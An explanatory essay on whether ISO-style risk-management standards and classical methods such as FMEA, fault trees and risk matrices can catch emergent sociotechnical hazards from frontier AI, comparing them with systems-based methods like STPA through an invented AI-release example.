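# Risk-management standards and advanced AI: do ISO-style frameworks handle sociotechnical and emergent hazards?

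## What the standards ask for and what counts as an emergent hazard

Risk management is how an organisation finds out what could affect its aims, judges how much that matters, and acts on the judgement. Banks, hospitals, airlines and chemical plants all do it, and standards bodies have published documents describing common ways to do it. The best known is ISO 31000, a set of general guidelines from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). More specialised documents cover techniques, product safety and, since 2023, artificial intelligence.

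Developers and researchers now borrow from these documents for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models and the systems that companies build on them. This is difficult because many of the hazards, or potential sources of harm, that worry people about such models come from a sociotechnical system rather than from the model alone. In a sociotechnical system, people, organisations, rules and technology produce the outcome together. The system might include the model, the customer who connects it to a payment system, the employee who checks its work, and the company under pressure to ship. An emergent hazard, in the strict sense, arises from interactions among such parts, and nobody can find it by examining the parts one at a time.

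People often conflate two questions when they ask whether ISO-style frameworks can deal with such hazards. The first is whether an organisation can apply a given framework or method to AI development at all. The second is whether an organisation that applies it will find the hazards that matter. ISO wrote ISO 31000 for any organisation and any type of risk, so it is easy to answer yes to the first question, but the second is much harder to answer.

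### The ISO 31000 cycle

The current edition of ISO 31000, ISO's *Risk management — Guidelines* (2018), is sixteen pages long. It covers principles, the organisational arrangements that support risk management (leadership, roles, resources), and a process. This section focuses on the process, which is a cycle of steps, and uses an imaginary company as an example. The company has trained a general-purpose model and must decide whether to release it next month to business customers, who will connect it to their own email, files and payment systems. All figures about the company are invented.

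The company starts with scope, context and criteria. The scope defines what activity the assessment covers and what it leaves out. The context includes laws, markets, customers and networks of dependencies outside the company, and culture, staff, contracts and information flows inside it. The criteria are the limits the company will later judge each risk against. ISO asks organisations to decide how much and what type of risk they will take, how they will measure likelihood and consequences, and how they will account for combinations and sequences of risks. This step strongly affects what an assessment finds. If the company limits the scope to the model, the assessment will miss anything that happens in a customer's payments department, however good the analysts are.

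In risk identification, the company looks for anything that might help or hinder its objectives, whether or not it controls the source. ISO asks organisations to consider factors such as vulnerabilities, changes in context, limits of knowledge and the biases of the people doing the work, as well as the relationships between these factors. The company's list includes several possibilities: the model might delete a customer's files by mistake, fraudsters might use it to write convincing invoices, a regulator might object, or a rival might release a better model first.

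Risk analysis means working out how likely each risk is, how bad it would be, how it connects with other risks, how well existing controls work, and how confident anyone can be in the answers. The answers can be descriptive where numbers aren't practical. Suppose the model deletes the wrong files in 3 of every 10,000 test tasks, and a filter stops two of those three. The company records a rate of 1 in 10,000 and notes that the test tasks were simpler than customers' real ones. ISO warns that highly uncertain events are hard to quantify, and suggests using a combination of techniques when such events have severe consequences.

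Risk evaluation compares the result with the criteria. If the company set a limit of 1 in 50,000, the deletion risk exceeds it. The company may then consider treatments, study the risk further or reconsider its objectives. If a risk meets the criteria, the company may keep its existing controls or do nothing more.

ISO lists seven options for treating risk, which an organisation can combine. The company can avoid the risk by calling off the release. It can remove the source by taking away the model's ability to delete files, change the likelihood by making customers confirm each deletion, or change the consequences by keeping backups. It can share the risk through insurance or contract terms, or retain it by an informed decision. It can also take or even increase a risk to pursue an opportunity, which would look odd to a safety engineer. ISO adds that a treatment can introduce new risks.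 For example, customers who have to confirm many deletions start clicking yes without reading.

Monitoring and review happen at every step and continue after release. The company watches logs, complaints and new ways customers connect the model, and returns to an earlier step when something changes. It also consults the people affected and keeps records throughout. ISO presents the steps in order but describes the process as iterative in practice.

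ISO 31000 gives guidelines, not requirements, so it cannot be used for certification, as Security Solutions Media (2018) noted when the current edition appeared. The responsible committee has drafted a third edition of ISO's *Risk management — Guidelines*, and the comment period on that draft had closed by 1 March 2026, according to ISO's project record.

### The documents around it

ISO lets organisations choose how to look for risks and analyse them. The only entry in its standard's bibliography is IEC 31010, *Risk management* (2019), a catalogue of 42 techniques from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), ISO's counterpart for electrical and electronic technology. The techniques range from brainstorming to bankers' "value at risk" calculations. Several are component-based methods, which look for failures of parts and trace their effects. In failure modes and effects analysis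 (FMEA), as IEC describes it, analysts ask how each item or process might fail to perform its function and what would follow, locally and globally. In fault tree analysis, they start from an unwanted event and work back to the conditions that could cause it.

The catalogue lists two techniques under a heading for interactions. Causal mapping represents people's beliefs about causes as a directed graph, and cross-impact analysis estimates how the occurrence of one event changes the probability of others. The catalogue also covers organisational factors through the cindynic approach, listed under another heading, in which analysts look for ignorance, omissions and divergences between stakeholders. But its contents list omits the best-known methods that safety researchers designed for whole systems: STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis, which looks for control actions that become unsafe in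 some context), FRAM (the Functional Resonance Analysis Method) and Net-HARMS (the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System).

IEC says the techniques it lists are most applicable where complexity is moderate and some information exists. For very novel or complex issues with little experience behind them, "conventional techniques of analysis might not be useful or meaningful", and IEC suggests using several techniques to reach a partial understanding. The release of a frontier model is much closer to this case than to one of moderate complexity. The 2019 text has a stability date of 2027, when the committee will reconfirm, amend, replace or withdraw it (IEC, 2019).

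ISO/IEC Guide 51 has a narrower purpose, which is to help committees that draft standards for products and systems build safety into them. The procedure in ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects — Guidelines for their inclusion in standards* (2014) is to identify the likely users, including vulnerable ones, along with the intended use and the "reasonably foreseeable misuse", then identify each hazard over the product's life, estimate the risk, and reduce it until it is tolerable. ISO/IEC confirmed the 2014 edition in July 2025. IEC published a supplement in March 2026, *Guidelines for safety-related risk assessment and risk reduction for collaborative safety system* (2026), on settings where people, machines and the operating context work together. The supplement moves the safety documents a step towards sociotechnical hazards, but it is also meant for people who write standards.

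Two documents deal with AI by name. ISO/IEC 23894 (*Information technology*, 2023) is in effect ISO 31000 adapted for organisations that develop, produce, deploy or use AI. Its opening clauses follow those of ISO 31000 almost heading by heading, and this first edition was still current in 2026. ISO/IEC 42001, also from 2023, instead sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines by which an organisation governs its AI work. An outside auditor can certify an organisation against it. According to Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), both standards primarily address narrow AI, which is built for particular tasks.

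In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published a voluntary framework, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). It has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. According to Ziosi and colleagues, organisations using it should specify why they are developing a system, what it needs, who has a stake in it and which settings matter. NIST is now revising version 1.0. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. NIST (2026) still listed that revision as a task in March.

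### Two definitions of risk

ISO defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The effect can be good or bad, and in practice the objectives are those of the organisation doing the assessment. ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, where harm means injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment.

One formal picture can hold both. Kaplan and Garrick's formulation of 1981, from which Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025), in *The Missing Variable*, set out, treats risk as a set of triplets:

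R = {⟨sᵢ, fᵢ, cᵢ⟩}, for i = 1 to n

Here sᵢ is a scenario, fᵢ its likelihood and cᵢ its possible harms. The two definitions differ in what c includes. To fit ISO 31000, c has to be widened to include anything that moves the organisation towards or away from its objectives. For Guide 51, c covers damage, whoever suffers it.

The imaginary company shows how different the answers can be. Suppose a pharmacy chain wants to use the model to answer patients' questions about doses. The chain serves 20 million patients a year, and tests suggest that wrong answers would seriously injure 1 in 100,000 of them, or 200 people. The contract puts liability on the chain and insurance covers most of the rest, so the company expects the injuries to cost it $5 million a year against $300 million in revenue. If its objectives are growth and profit, it has treated the risk by sharing it, and the remaining risk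 is well within its criteria, so it releases the model. Under the safety definition, the risk is unchanged, because the contract and insurance don't prevent any of the 200 injuries. Whether that level of risk is tolerable depends, under Guide 51, on the current values of society.

The definitions also disagree about a rival's earlier launch, which is a risk under ISO 31000 but not a safety risk. IEC notes that both taking and not taking an opportunity are sources of risk, so even calling off the release would count as risky, although it removes the danger to patients.

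ISO 31000 does not necessarily permit the pharmacy deal. ISO asks organisations to consider their obligations and stakeholders' views when setting criteria, and to justify treatments on more than economic grounds. A company whose objectives included "no serious injury to patients" would reach much the same answer under either definition, but each company writes its own objectives. Ziosi and colleagues address this by taking their structure from ISO 31000 and giving priority to Guide 51 for content. They also use "mitigation" instead of ISO's "treatment" to exclude options such as transfer and acceptance, which leave the harm unchanged.

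The safety definition also omits some harms to society. Ziosi and colleagues describe Guide 51 as concerned with harm to people, society and infrastructure, but the guide's definition of harm covers only health, property and the environment. Large volumes of synthetic text could leave voters unable to trust anything they read without injuring anyone or damaging anything. ISO's wider definition can cover this case, provided that some organisation counts public trust among its objectives.

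### Four meanings of "emergent"

The word "emergent" causes at least as much trouble as "risk", because people who write about AI and safety use it for four different things. (The phrase "emerging risk" is a false friend. It refers to a risk that is new or changing, and ISO has a separate technical specification for it, ISO/TS 31050.)

When systems engineers call safety emergent, they mean that it belongs to the whole system rather than to any one part. Flehmig and colleagues, drawing on a textbook of sociotechnical systems theory, describe emergence as novel, unanticipated behaviour that arises when components interact, so analysts cannot predict some accidents by studying components in isolation. Their example is complacency, where a highly reliable AI system and untrained, inattentive operators together produce a culture in which people rely on the system. In the release case, the model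 rarely errs, the reviewers know their instructions and the dashboard works, so each part would have passed its own test on the day of release. But after three months of clean reports, the reviewers approve each payment in two seconds, and the one bad payment goes through.

Flehmig and colleagues looked for a term representing such effects in the risk expressions of the standards and the wider literature, and found none. The finding is fair but slightly harsh on ISO, which offers no equation and does list culture, human behaviour, complexity and connectivity among the things to consider. They propose multiplying the whole set of triplets by a factor for sociotechnical alignment, which can go up to 2. A well-matched combination of AI system, operators and organisation gives a value below 1 and lowers the risk, while a badly matched one raises it. This doesn't solve the harder half of the problem,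 because the factor only scales the risk from scenarios already on the list, and an emergent hazard will often be a scenario that nobody thought of.

Net-HARMS uses "emergent" more specifically, for a new risk that appears when other risks combine. Analysts identify what could go wrong in individual tasks, then ask how each failure affects the tasks linked to it. Suppose the company's evaluation team delivers late and the release board is working to a fixed date. Either problem is manageable alone, but together they create a further risk that the board signs off on test results from the previous version of the model. ISO allows for this kind of risk. Its definition of a risk source covers elements that act "alone or in combination", and it notes that consequences can escalate through cascading effects. But it gives no procedure for tracing the combinations.

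Machine-learning researchers usually use "emergent" differently, to describe an ability or tendency that appears in a model although nobody intended it. For example, the company trains its model to handle office work and discovers that it can also find security flaws in customers' software. Such an ability is not necessarily emergent in the strict sense, since someone testing the model on its own might well find it. It is emergent in that sense if it appears only after a customer adds certain tools, or when several copies work together. Ziosi and colleagues observe that frontier systems' capabilities depend on context, prompting, tools and interactions with downstream systems, and that methods for anticipating misuse remain immature. Guide 51's notion of foreseeable misuse is of limited help because it is based on "readily predictable human behaviour", and here the model's abilities are unpredictable.

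Harm can also accumulate across a society with no single release to blame. If forty companies each release a model that makes online information slightly less reliable, every one of them could honestly assess its own effect and find it negligible. ISO mentions cumulative effects, and IEC notes that consequences may escape notice or measurement at first and build up over time. But an organisation that follows ISO 31000 assesses how uncertainty affects its own objectives, and a harm spread thinly over a population may barely affect any one organisation's. ISO also asks decision-makers to consider consequences for external stakeholders, but all forty companies could do so and still each find almost no harm. The revision of the NIST framework matters here because deleting the references to misinformation would remove one prompt for companies to consider it, though they could still do so.

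A framework may handle one of these hazards and miss another. A developer that tests every model rigorously for dangerous abilities, and adds safeguards when a model crosses a capability threshold (a preset level of ability), has a decent chance of catching the unexpected talent for finding security flaws. Those tests would not detect that reviewers have stopped reading. A careful study of the review process might detect that, but it could miss the model's new talent, and neither method would identify the hazard in the case of the forty companies. A claim that a framework "covers emergent risk" therefore means little unless it specifies which kind.

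### Framework and technique

ISO prescribes a process but leaves the choice of technique open, saying that an organisation "can use a range of techniques" to identify its risks. Two companies could both identify, analyse and evaluate risks as ISO asks and still find different hazards. One lists the model, the filter, the logging service and the reviewers in an FMEA table, asks how each could fail, and finds that a filter outage would go unnoticed for hours. The other uses STPA and finds that a reviewer relying on an out-of-date dashboard could approve a harmful payment even though no component had failed.

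The framework and the techniques therefore need to be judged separately. If FMEA misses a hazard, that counts against FMEA, or against the decision to rely on it, and the cycle itself may be sound. Likewise, finding the hazard with STPA doesn't count in favor of ISO 31000 merely because someone ran STPA inside it. Defenders of the standards can fairly answer many criticisms by pointing out that they apply to a technique rather than to the framework.

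But a framework that allows every technique gives no assurance that an organisation has picked a suitable one, and IEC itself doubts the conventional techniques for novel and complex problems. A better technique also cannot correct every choice made earlier in the cycle. If the company limits its scope to the model and its criteria to effects on its own finances, even an analyst using the best method available will not examine what happens at the pharmacy.

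## Reviews of established risk assessment methods

ISO lets organisations choose their own techniques, and many use failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), hazard and operability studies (HAZOP), fault trees or risk matrices. All four predate modern AI by decades, and engineers developed the first three for physical equipment. Whether they can reveal hazards that arise from interactions between people, companies and AI models depends on what each one prompts an analyst to look for.

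### Four classical methods

An FMEA worksheet has a row for each way part of the system might fail, with the cause and effects. Many teams also score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and how hard it is to detect, then multiply the three scores to get a risk priority number. An outage of the imaginary company's payment filter might score 8, 3 and 7, which gives 168, so the team would deal with it before a failure that scores 60.

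HAZOP also goes through a system element by element, but a facilitator prompts the group with guide words such as "no", "less" or "late", and the group asks what each would mean for the element's intended function. For the log that records the model's payments, "no" could mean that the log has stopped, "less" that it drops entries, and "late" that it shows reviewers yesterday's payments. The guide words help the group notice deviations short of a breakdown.

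In a fault tree, analysts link the unwanted event at the top, such as a fraudulent payment leaving a customer's account, to the conditions below it. They use an AND gate where the event needs every condition and an OR gate where any one is enough. If they have probabilities for the conditions at the bottom, they can calculate the probability of the event at the top.

Managers use a risk matrix to rank hazards they have already identified. The matrix is a grid with likelihood on one axis and severity on the other, each usually divided into three to five levels, and the colour of a risk's cell indicates its urgency.

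FMEA and fault trees treat accidents as chains of events. In Heinrich's 1931 domino theory, each event triggers the next until someone is hurt. Qureshi and Campbell (2009), in *Systemic Safety and Accident Modelling of Complex Socio-technical Systems*, connect both methods to this theory and object that it encourages a search for a single root cause, although the starting point of a chain is arbitrary. In their example, two American F-15 fighters shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq in April 1994, killing 26 people. The equipment on the aircraft was working correctly, so an investigator who stops at the last event before the deaths will blame the F-15 pilots and miss the incompatible radios and the poor coordination at the top of the command.

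This criticism is a little unfair to fault trees, since an AND gate represents several conditions that must coincide. James Reason's Swiss cheese model also allows for several causes. It depicts defences as slices with holes, some left by management decisions made long before, and an accident happens when the holes line up. But Qureshi and Campbell point out that causation in the model still runs in one direction and that the model shows a fixed organisation, whereas real weaknesses come and go. HAZOP has a similar limitation, because the group traces the causes and effects of one deviation at a time. A risk matrix does not represent causes.

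### Two checks on a payment

Classical methods can calculate how often a set of safeguards will fail from the failure rate of each one. Suppose every payment passes through an automated filter and then a human reviewer, and each misses a fraudulent payment with probability 0.01. If their misses are independent, both miss the same payment with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, so on average 100 of every million fraudulent payments get through.

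Now suppose that a tenth of each check's misses come from a shared cause that defeats both. For example, the filter and the reviewer might look up bank details in the same database, which a fraudster has altered. Writing p for the chance of a miss and β for the shared fraction:

P(both miss) = βp + ((1 − β)p)² = 0.001 + 0.000081 ≈ 0.0011

About 1,080 of the million payments now get through, about eleven times as many. The shared cause accounts for almost all of them, so a third check that used the same database would only lower the probability to about 0.0010.

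Fault trees can handle this problem once analysts know that the two checks share a database. Analysts add the database to the tree as an event that defeats both checks, and the tree then gives the right probability. But they have to learn about the shared database from another source and estimate how often it defeats both checks.

The classical methods have more trouble when nothing fails. Suppose the filter holds any payment above $10,000, and the reviewer confirms that the recipient is on the list of approved suppliers, which the model keeps up to date. A fraudster emails an invoice for $45,000, payable in five instalments. The model adds the sender to the list and makes five payments of $9,000. The filter correctly passes five payments below its limit, the reviewer correctly finds the supplier on the list, and the customer loses $45,000. Neither check missed anything it was supposed to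 catch, so a calculation based on misses would give a risk of zero.

An analyst who had already thought of this scenario could draw it as a fault tree. But asking how each part might fail is a poor way to discover the scenario, because every part works as intended.

ICAO's *Safety Risk Management Methodologies* (2026), guidance from the UN civil aviation agency, describes a real case of this kind. An engine manufacturer had built in a system to protect against dangerous situations, such as one engine being stuck in full forward thrust while the other is in full reverse. On two flights, two years apart, the system shut down both engines as the aircraft slowed on the runway after landing, and the crews could not restart them. The events had no serious effect on safety. Investigators found no failed part and no breach of procedure by the pilots, and concluded that the engines had performed "as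 expected".

ICAO uses the case to argue for systems-based methods, which model the whole system and look for unsafe interactions. Engineers had already reviewed this protection system from a systems perspective shortly before it entered airline service. They found a few dozen scenarios that development and certification had overlooked, but the shutdowns still happened. ICAO does not say whether a double shutdown on landing was among them.

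In its other, more favourable example, an aircraft manufacturer used both kinds of method on a smoke control system and identified 43 safety constraints. Existing requirements and standard processes supplied 19 of them, and only the systems approach could find another 16, more than a third of the total. The remaining 8 would normally have emerged late in development, but the systems approach found them earlier. These figures are one company's count of its own work, without a controlled comparison.

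### Rasmussen's model of accidents

The most influential alternative to modelling accidents as a chain of events comes from the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) treats safety as a problem of control across several levels of society. Legislators pass laws, regulators and industry associations turn them into rules, companies turn the rules into policies and plans, and staff carry out the work. At each level, people make decisions under pressures of their own, such as competition, public opinion or fast technical change.

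Rasmussen's second idea is that work practices migrate. People have some freedom in how they do their jobs, within three limits: the company must not go bankrupt, the workload must be bearable, and the work must be safe enough. Management demands efficiency to avoid bankruptcy, and staff find easier ways to work to reduce their workload. Both pressures tend to move practice towards the safety limit. Safety campaigns counter this movement, but nobody knows exactly where the limit lies until someone crosses it.

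Rasmussen applies this to the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. A shipyard had added equipment that made the ship heavier, truck companies routinely overloaded their vehicles, passenger managers let too many people aboard, and operations managers put the crew under time pressure and moved the ship to a port with a different berth. Each department was trying to save money or time, and none could see how its decision depended on the others. A causal tree can represent this accident, as Rasmussen's does, but it is easier to draw afterwards, when investigators know which decisions belong in it.

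In the release example, the reviewers who approve each payment in two seconds have migrated in this way. A worksheet completed before release would describe how the reviewers were meant to work.

### The review of 342 methods

Dallat, Salmon and Goode (2019), in *Risky systems versus risky people*, asked how many risk assessment methods take account of accidents like these. They systematically searched the literature, collected 342 methods from a range of safety-critical fields, and judged each against the seven tenets of Rasmussen's model. ICAO has since adapted their criteria, and the table gives ICAO's version in plain words.

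| Tenet | What the model holds | What a method should do |
|---|---|---|
| Many actors and levels | Everyone's decisions affect safety, from government to front-line staff | Identify the people, decisions and actions behind a task |
| Many contributing factors | Accidents usually have several causes at several levels | Consider several hazards, within and between levels |
| Vertical integration | Mismatches between levels can cause accidents | Create chances for people at all levels to communicate about hazards |
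| Feedback | People often cannot see the effects of their own decisions | Let people check that others received and understood a decision |
| External pressure | Cost, competition and effort change risks over time | Examine outside pressures at every level and keep looking for new hazards |
| Migration of practices | Practices drift at several levels, not only at the front line | Allow assessment to continue as work changes |
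| Erosion of defences | Drift weakens defences until some event triggers an accident | Take account of how people currently work and why |

Dallat and colleagues found that most of the 342 methods did not fit the model. Most focus on the "sharp end", meaning front-line workers and their immediate surroundings, and treat accidents largely as linear chains of events. Such methods miss risks that emerge among supervisors, managers, regulators and governments. Dallat and colleagues conclude that most existing methods "may be inadequate" for complex sociotechnical systems.

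That "may" is important because the review judges the theory behind each method, not its results. The review did not apply the methods to the same system and count the hazards each one found. A good analyst using a method that scores badly might still identify the risk from an overworked regulator, and a method that satisfies every tenet might be too laborious for its users to finish. *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods* (2022) reports a test of results, in which researchers measured the consistency and accuracy of three systems-based methods.

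Some of the criteria also go beyond analysis. A fault tree is a diagram and cannot create communication between a board and its engineers. An organisation can establish that communication with almost any method if it invites the right people, so a low score for vertical integration may partly reflect the method's intended use.

The review also depends on Rasmussen being right about accidents. The Australian Institute of Health & Safety's *Systems and Systems Thinking* (2023), a textbook chapter that Salmon co-wrote, offers evidence for this. Salmon and other researchers had coded more than 5,500 contributing factors from published accident analyses and found factors at all six levels, from government policy down to equipment. However, the analyses all used AcciMap, a method Rasmussen devised for mapping causes onto such levels, so the analysts were already looking for factors at each one.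 By the chapter's counts, more than four-fifths of the factors belonged to the two lowest levels, which cover the people doing the work, their equipment and their surroundings. A count of factors can't show whether these two levels deserve most of the attention they get, whether investigators record more detail close to the event, or whether one government decision can matter more than twenty details of equipment.

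The review formed part of Dallat's doctoral research on outdoor activities such as school camping and rafting trips. In *More than People, Equipment and Environment*, Dallat (2018) adds that the few methods that do fit systems thinking were too complex or too hard to use for the people who run such trips. Dallat then developed a new method, Net-HARMS, to fill the gap. The reviewers therefore had some interest in finding a gap, but the finding is plausible given how FMEA and fault trees work.

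ICAO takes a similar view of a much smaller set of methods. According to Psych Safety's *Safety Risk Management Methodologies*, an online summary of the ICAO guidance, the risk matrix fails five of the seven tenets, and only STPA and FRAM, two systems-based methods, satisfy all seven. For simple systems, however, ICAO rates the matrix as relevant and qualifies its ratings of STPA and FRAM. These ratings are a panel's judgements and are not based on data, so they show that an official body has taken up Dallat and colleagues' conclusion but do not test it independently. *Risk assessment methods for process safety, process security and resilience*, a review of articles from 2000 to 2022, found a shift in the chemical industry towards FRAM and STAMP, the accident model on which STPA is based.

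### Ten techniques for AGI companies

Several companies say they aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) looked for established techniques that these companies could use to assess catastrophic risks, such as several million deaths or a severe disruption of the global order. They started with the IEC's catalogue and added techniques from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories, for a total of more than 100.

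Koessler and Schuett dropped techniques that cover only business risks or neglect rare disasters, along with many that engineers had developed for hardware, including FMEA, HAZOP and fault trees. They thought these might be too simplistic for risks that involve complex interactions, which agrees with Dallat and colleagues' conclusion. Of the remaining techniques, they favoured those that deal with interactions, combine different people's views or help people think about the future.

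They also excluded techniques for helping people perform routine tasks reliably, because no employee of an AGI company seemed to have a routine task that could cause a catastrophe if done badly. They said this should change if employees began to oversee dangerous AI systems. Someone who approves an AI agent's actions all day has roughly that kind of job.

Koessler and Schuett sorted the ten surviving techniques into three grades: strongly recommended, recommended and encouraged.

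| Technique | What analysts do with it | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Risk typologies and taxonomies | Sort known risks into categories and look for gaps | Strongly recommended |
| Delphi technique | Collect expert forecasts over several anonymous rounds | Strongly recommended |
| Risk matrices | Rank risks by likelihood and severity | Strongly recommended |
| Scenario analysis | Work forwards from possible futures to their risks | Recommended |
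| Fishbone method | Work backwards from a risk to its causes | Recommended |
| Causal mapping | Draw how events influence one another | Recommended |
| Bow tie analysis | Place controls between an event and its causes and consequences | Recommended |
| Cross-impact analysis | Estimate how one event changes the odds of others | Encouraged |
| STPA | Look for control actions that become unsafe in some context | Encouraged |
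| Checklists | Put set questions to staff before routine decisions | Encouraged |

The grades depend at least as much on a method's convenience as on its ability to find emergent hazards. STPA and cross-impact analysis deal directly with interactions but get the lowest grade because they take a lot of time and skill. Koessler and Schuett advise companies to begin with bow tie analysis and use STPA to expand on complex issues. They note that a bow tie assumes a linear chain and does not suit problems such as competition between developers. A company short of time could easily stop after the bow tie analysis.

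The grades are also expert judgements, and there was little evidence about the techniques' accuracy. Koessler and Schuett found no empirical studies of the accuracy of cross-impact analysis. They found one for long-range Delphi forecasts, in which participants correctly judged whether 14 of 18 scenarios about American mental health care would occur over 30 years.

A fishbone diagram places the risk at the head and categories of cause, such as equipment or management, along the bones. Analysts fill in each bone by repeatedly asking why. The diagram has no place for feedback loops or causes that reinforce one another. If the team forgets a category, it misses every cause in that category. When people have already thought about a subject for years, the exercise may only organize what they know.

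Typologies and taxonomies take a long time to build (one from Google DeepMind on language models had 23 authors) and will almost certainly leave something out. Koessler and Schuett therefore want each company to keep at least two typologies of catastrophic risk. Such schemes also usually aim to put each risk in exactly one category, which is a problem for emergent hazards. For example, a late evaluation belongs under testing and a fixed launch date under management, so a risk that requires both has no obvious category. A typology with two or more dimensions can help, because people can look at an empty cell and imagine what might belong in it. Koessler and Schuett use an existing typology of global catastrophes this way and arrive at a scenario in which food supplies collapse after coming to depend entirely on AI systems that people trust too much.

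Koessler and Schuett wrote their review just after the release of GPT-4, when they could find no public information on whether AGI companies had typologies of catastrophic risk. They said that the ten techniques would not be enough and that companies should also test models for dangerous capabilities. Of these methods, companies have since most visibly adopted capability testing, as their public safety frameworks now centre on capability thresholds. Researchers have also tried STPA on AI systems and built numerical models of particular AI risks. A company could be using fishbone diagrams or Delphi rounds internally without outsiders knowing.

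### Risk matrices and the case against the standards

The strong recommendation for risk matrices is the most questionable of the ten. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) credits Anthony Cox with starting a backlash against them more than a decade earlier by proving that a matrix can rank risks worse than chance.

Even a two-by-two risk matrix can rank a smaller risk above a larger one. Suppose a risk counts as likely if its probability is above 0.5 a year and as severe if it would cost more than $500,000. Risks that are neither are green, and risks that are only one of the two are yellow. Risk A has a probability of 0.4 and would cost $350,000, so it is green, with an expected loss of $140,000. Risk B has a probability of 0.6 and would cost $150,000, so it is yellow, but its expected loss is only $90,000. A manager who goes by colour would deal with Risk B first. For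 both risks, the probability and the cost in millions of dollars add up to 0.75. If that were true of all the company's risks, every yellow risk would have a smaller expected loss than every green one, and ranking them by colour would be less accurate than ranking them at random.

Koessler and Schuett acknowledge that the steps on a scale may be unequal, so two risks in the lowest category do not necessarily add up to one in the next. They also acknowledge that splitting a risk into finer parts lowers the rating of each part, so a company could make a risk look less serious without reducing it. They suggest adding a top severity category called "global" and replacing likelihood with vulnerability when nobody can estimate the likelihood. These changes might improve the ranking of listed hazards, but they would not help identify hazards missing from the list.

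ISO 31000 does not require a matrix, which is a good reply to critics who treat Cox's result as an argument against the standard. The imaginary company judged its deletion risk against a numerical limit, without a matrix, and the IEC's catalogue lists the matrix as one option among many. This reply is weaker in practice if organisations use a matrix by default, as Psych Safety says corporate safety managers do almost everywhere.

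A broader complaint is that standards hold back the science of risk. According to ICAO, the strengths of ISO 31000 include global recognition and broad international consensus, and its weaknesses include a focus on enterprise management that is "sometimes at odds with risk science", for example in how it defines risk. Consensus could make this weakness last longer, because once trainers, consultants and auditors have all learned one definition, a researcher with a better one has to persuade an international committee before most practitioners hear of it.

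The objection is stronger for definitions than for techniques, since an organisation that knows about STPA can adopt it without waiting for a new edition of the standard. ICAO finds ISO 31000 light on detail and refers readers to the IEC's catalogue for practical options, but the catalogue omits STPA, so Koessler and Schuett had to add it themselves.

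## How STPA analyses a system

Analysts who use STPA look for inadequate control, and they treat a failed part as only one of its causes. The idea comes from STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* and developed in *Engineering a Safer World* (2012). In STAMP, a system has to stay within safety constraints, such as a minimum distance between aircraft, and an accident happens when nothing enforces a constraint well enough. The reason can be a broken valve, a procedure that nobody updated, or two departments whose sensible decisions conflict.

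STAMP takes the systems engineers' view that safety is a property of the whole system. Leveson's example is a gun, which is as reliable in a crowded shopping mall as in an empty desert but much less safe. Similarly, if a language model gets a drug dose wrong, the error does no harm in a detective story but could kill someone in a pharmacy.

### Control loops

The basic unit of the model is the control loop. In a simple example, a thermostat is the controller and the air in the room is the controlled process. The controller influences the process through control actions, such as switching the heater on or off, and receives feedback, such as temperature readings. It also needs a process model, which represents the state of the process and how it changes. A thermostat's process model holds little more than the current and desired temperatures, while an air traffic controller has to keep track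 of many aircraft at once.

*Engineering a Safer World* gives four conditions for control: the controller must have a goal, be able to affect the process, have a model of it, and be able to observe its state. Many accidents happen because the process model is wrong. When the Mars Polar Lander unfolded its legs during descent, the movement set off the sensors meant to detect the ground. The software registered a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres up. It met its requirements, but these left out the false signals, even though engineers knew the legs would produce them.

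In STPA, laws, insurance, incentives and company culture all count as controls. Control also doesn't imply obedience. For example, air traffic controllers direct pilots, but a pilot may disregard an instruction if following it would make the flight unsafe.

### Losses and hazards

Leveson's *An STPA Primer* (2013) describes hazard analysis as "investigating an accident before it happens". The standard guide to STPA, a handbook by Leveson and Thomas (2018), divides this work into four steps. The imaginary AI company again serves as the example. Its release committee can approve a new version of the model, hold it back, or withdraw a version already in service. It bases these decisions on reports from the evaluation team.

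The analysts begin by asking what the people with a stake in the system cannot accept losing. Here they settle on two losses: injury to members of the public, and customers' loss of money or files. They then identify hazards, which Leveson and Thomas define as system states that will lead to a loss under some worst-case conditions in the environment. The company's analysts choose two:

- **Harmful version:** the company is supplying a version of the model that exceeds its limits for harmful errors.
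- **Lost service:** the company has stopped supplying the model while customers depend on it and have no substitute.

Either hazard can lead to either loss. A harmful version might give a patient the wrong dose or delete a customer's files. If the service disappears overnight, a pharmacy can no longer check doses and a business misses its payments.

A hazard should be a state of the whole system that its designers can influence. Leveson and Thomas give the example of a nuclear plant, whose engineers can't control the wind that might carry radioactive material to a town but can control whether the plant releases any. Similarly, the AI company can't control whether a fraudster writes to a customer, so that isn't a hazard. "An evaluator is overworked" is a possible cause rather than a hazard, and analysts who write down causes this early tend to overlook less obvious ones. Leveson and Thomas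 recommend listing no more than about seven to ten hazards.

The analysts invert each hazard to get a safety constraint, such as "the company must not supply a version that exceeds its limits". They can also add a constraint for when prevention fails, such as "if the company supplies such a version, it must detect this and limit the damage".

Choosing losses is harder for AI than for aircraft. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024), which applies STPA to three AI systems, points out that everyone agrees a plane crash is unsafe, but people dispute which effects of AI count as harms. STPA can accommodate any loss a stakeholder cares about, including damage to a company's reputation, so it works with either definition of risk in the standards. But a narrow choice of losses limits the analysis, just as a narrow scope does in ISO's cycle.

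### The control structure

Next, the analysts draw the system as a set of control loops. They place each controller above what it controls, with arrows pointing down for control actions and up for feedback. The handbook's minimum is one controller, one control action and one controlled process.

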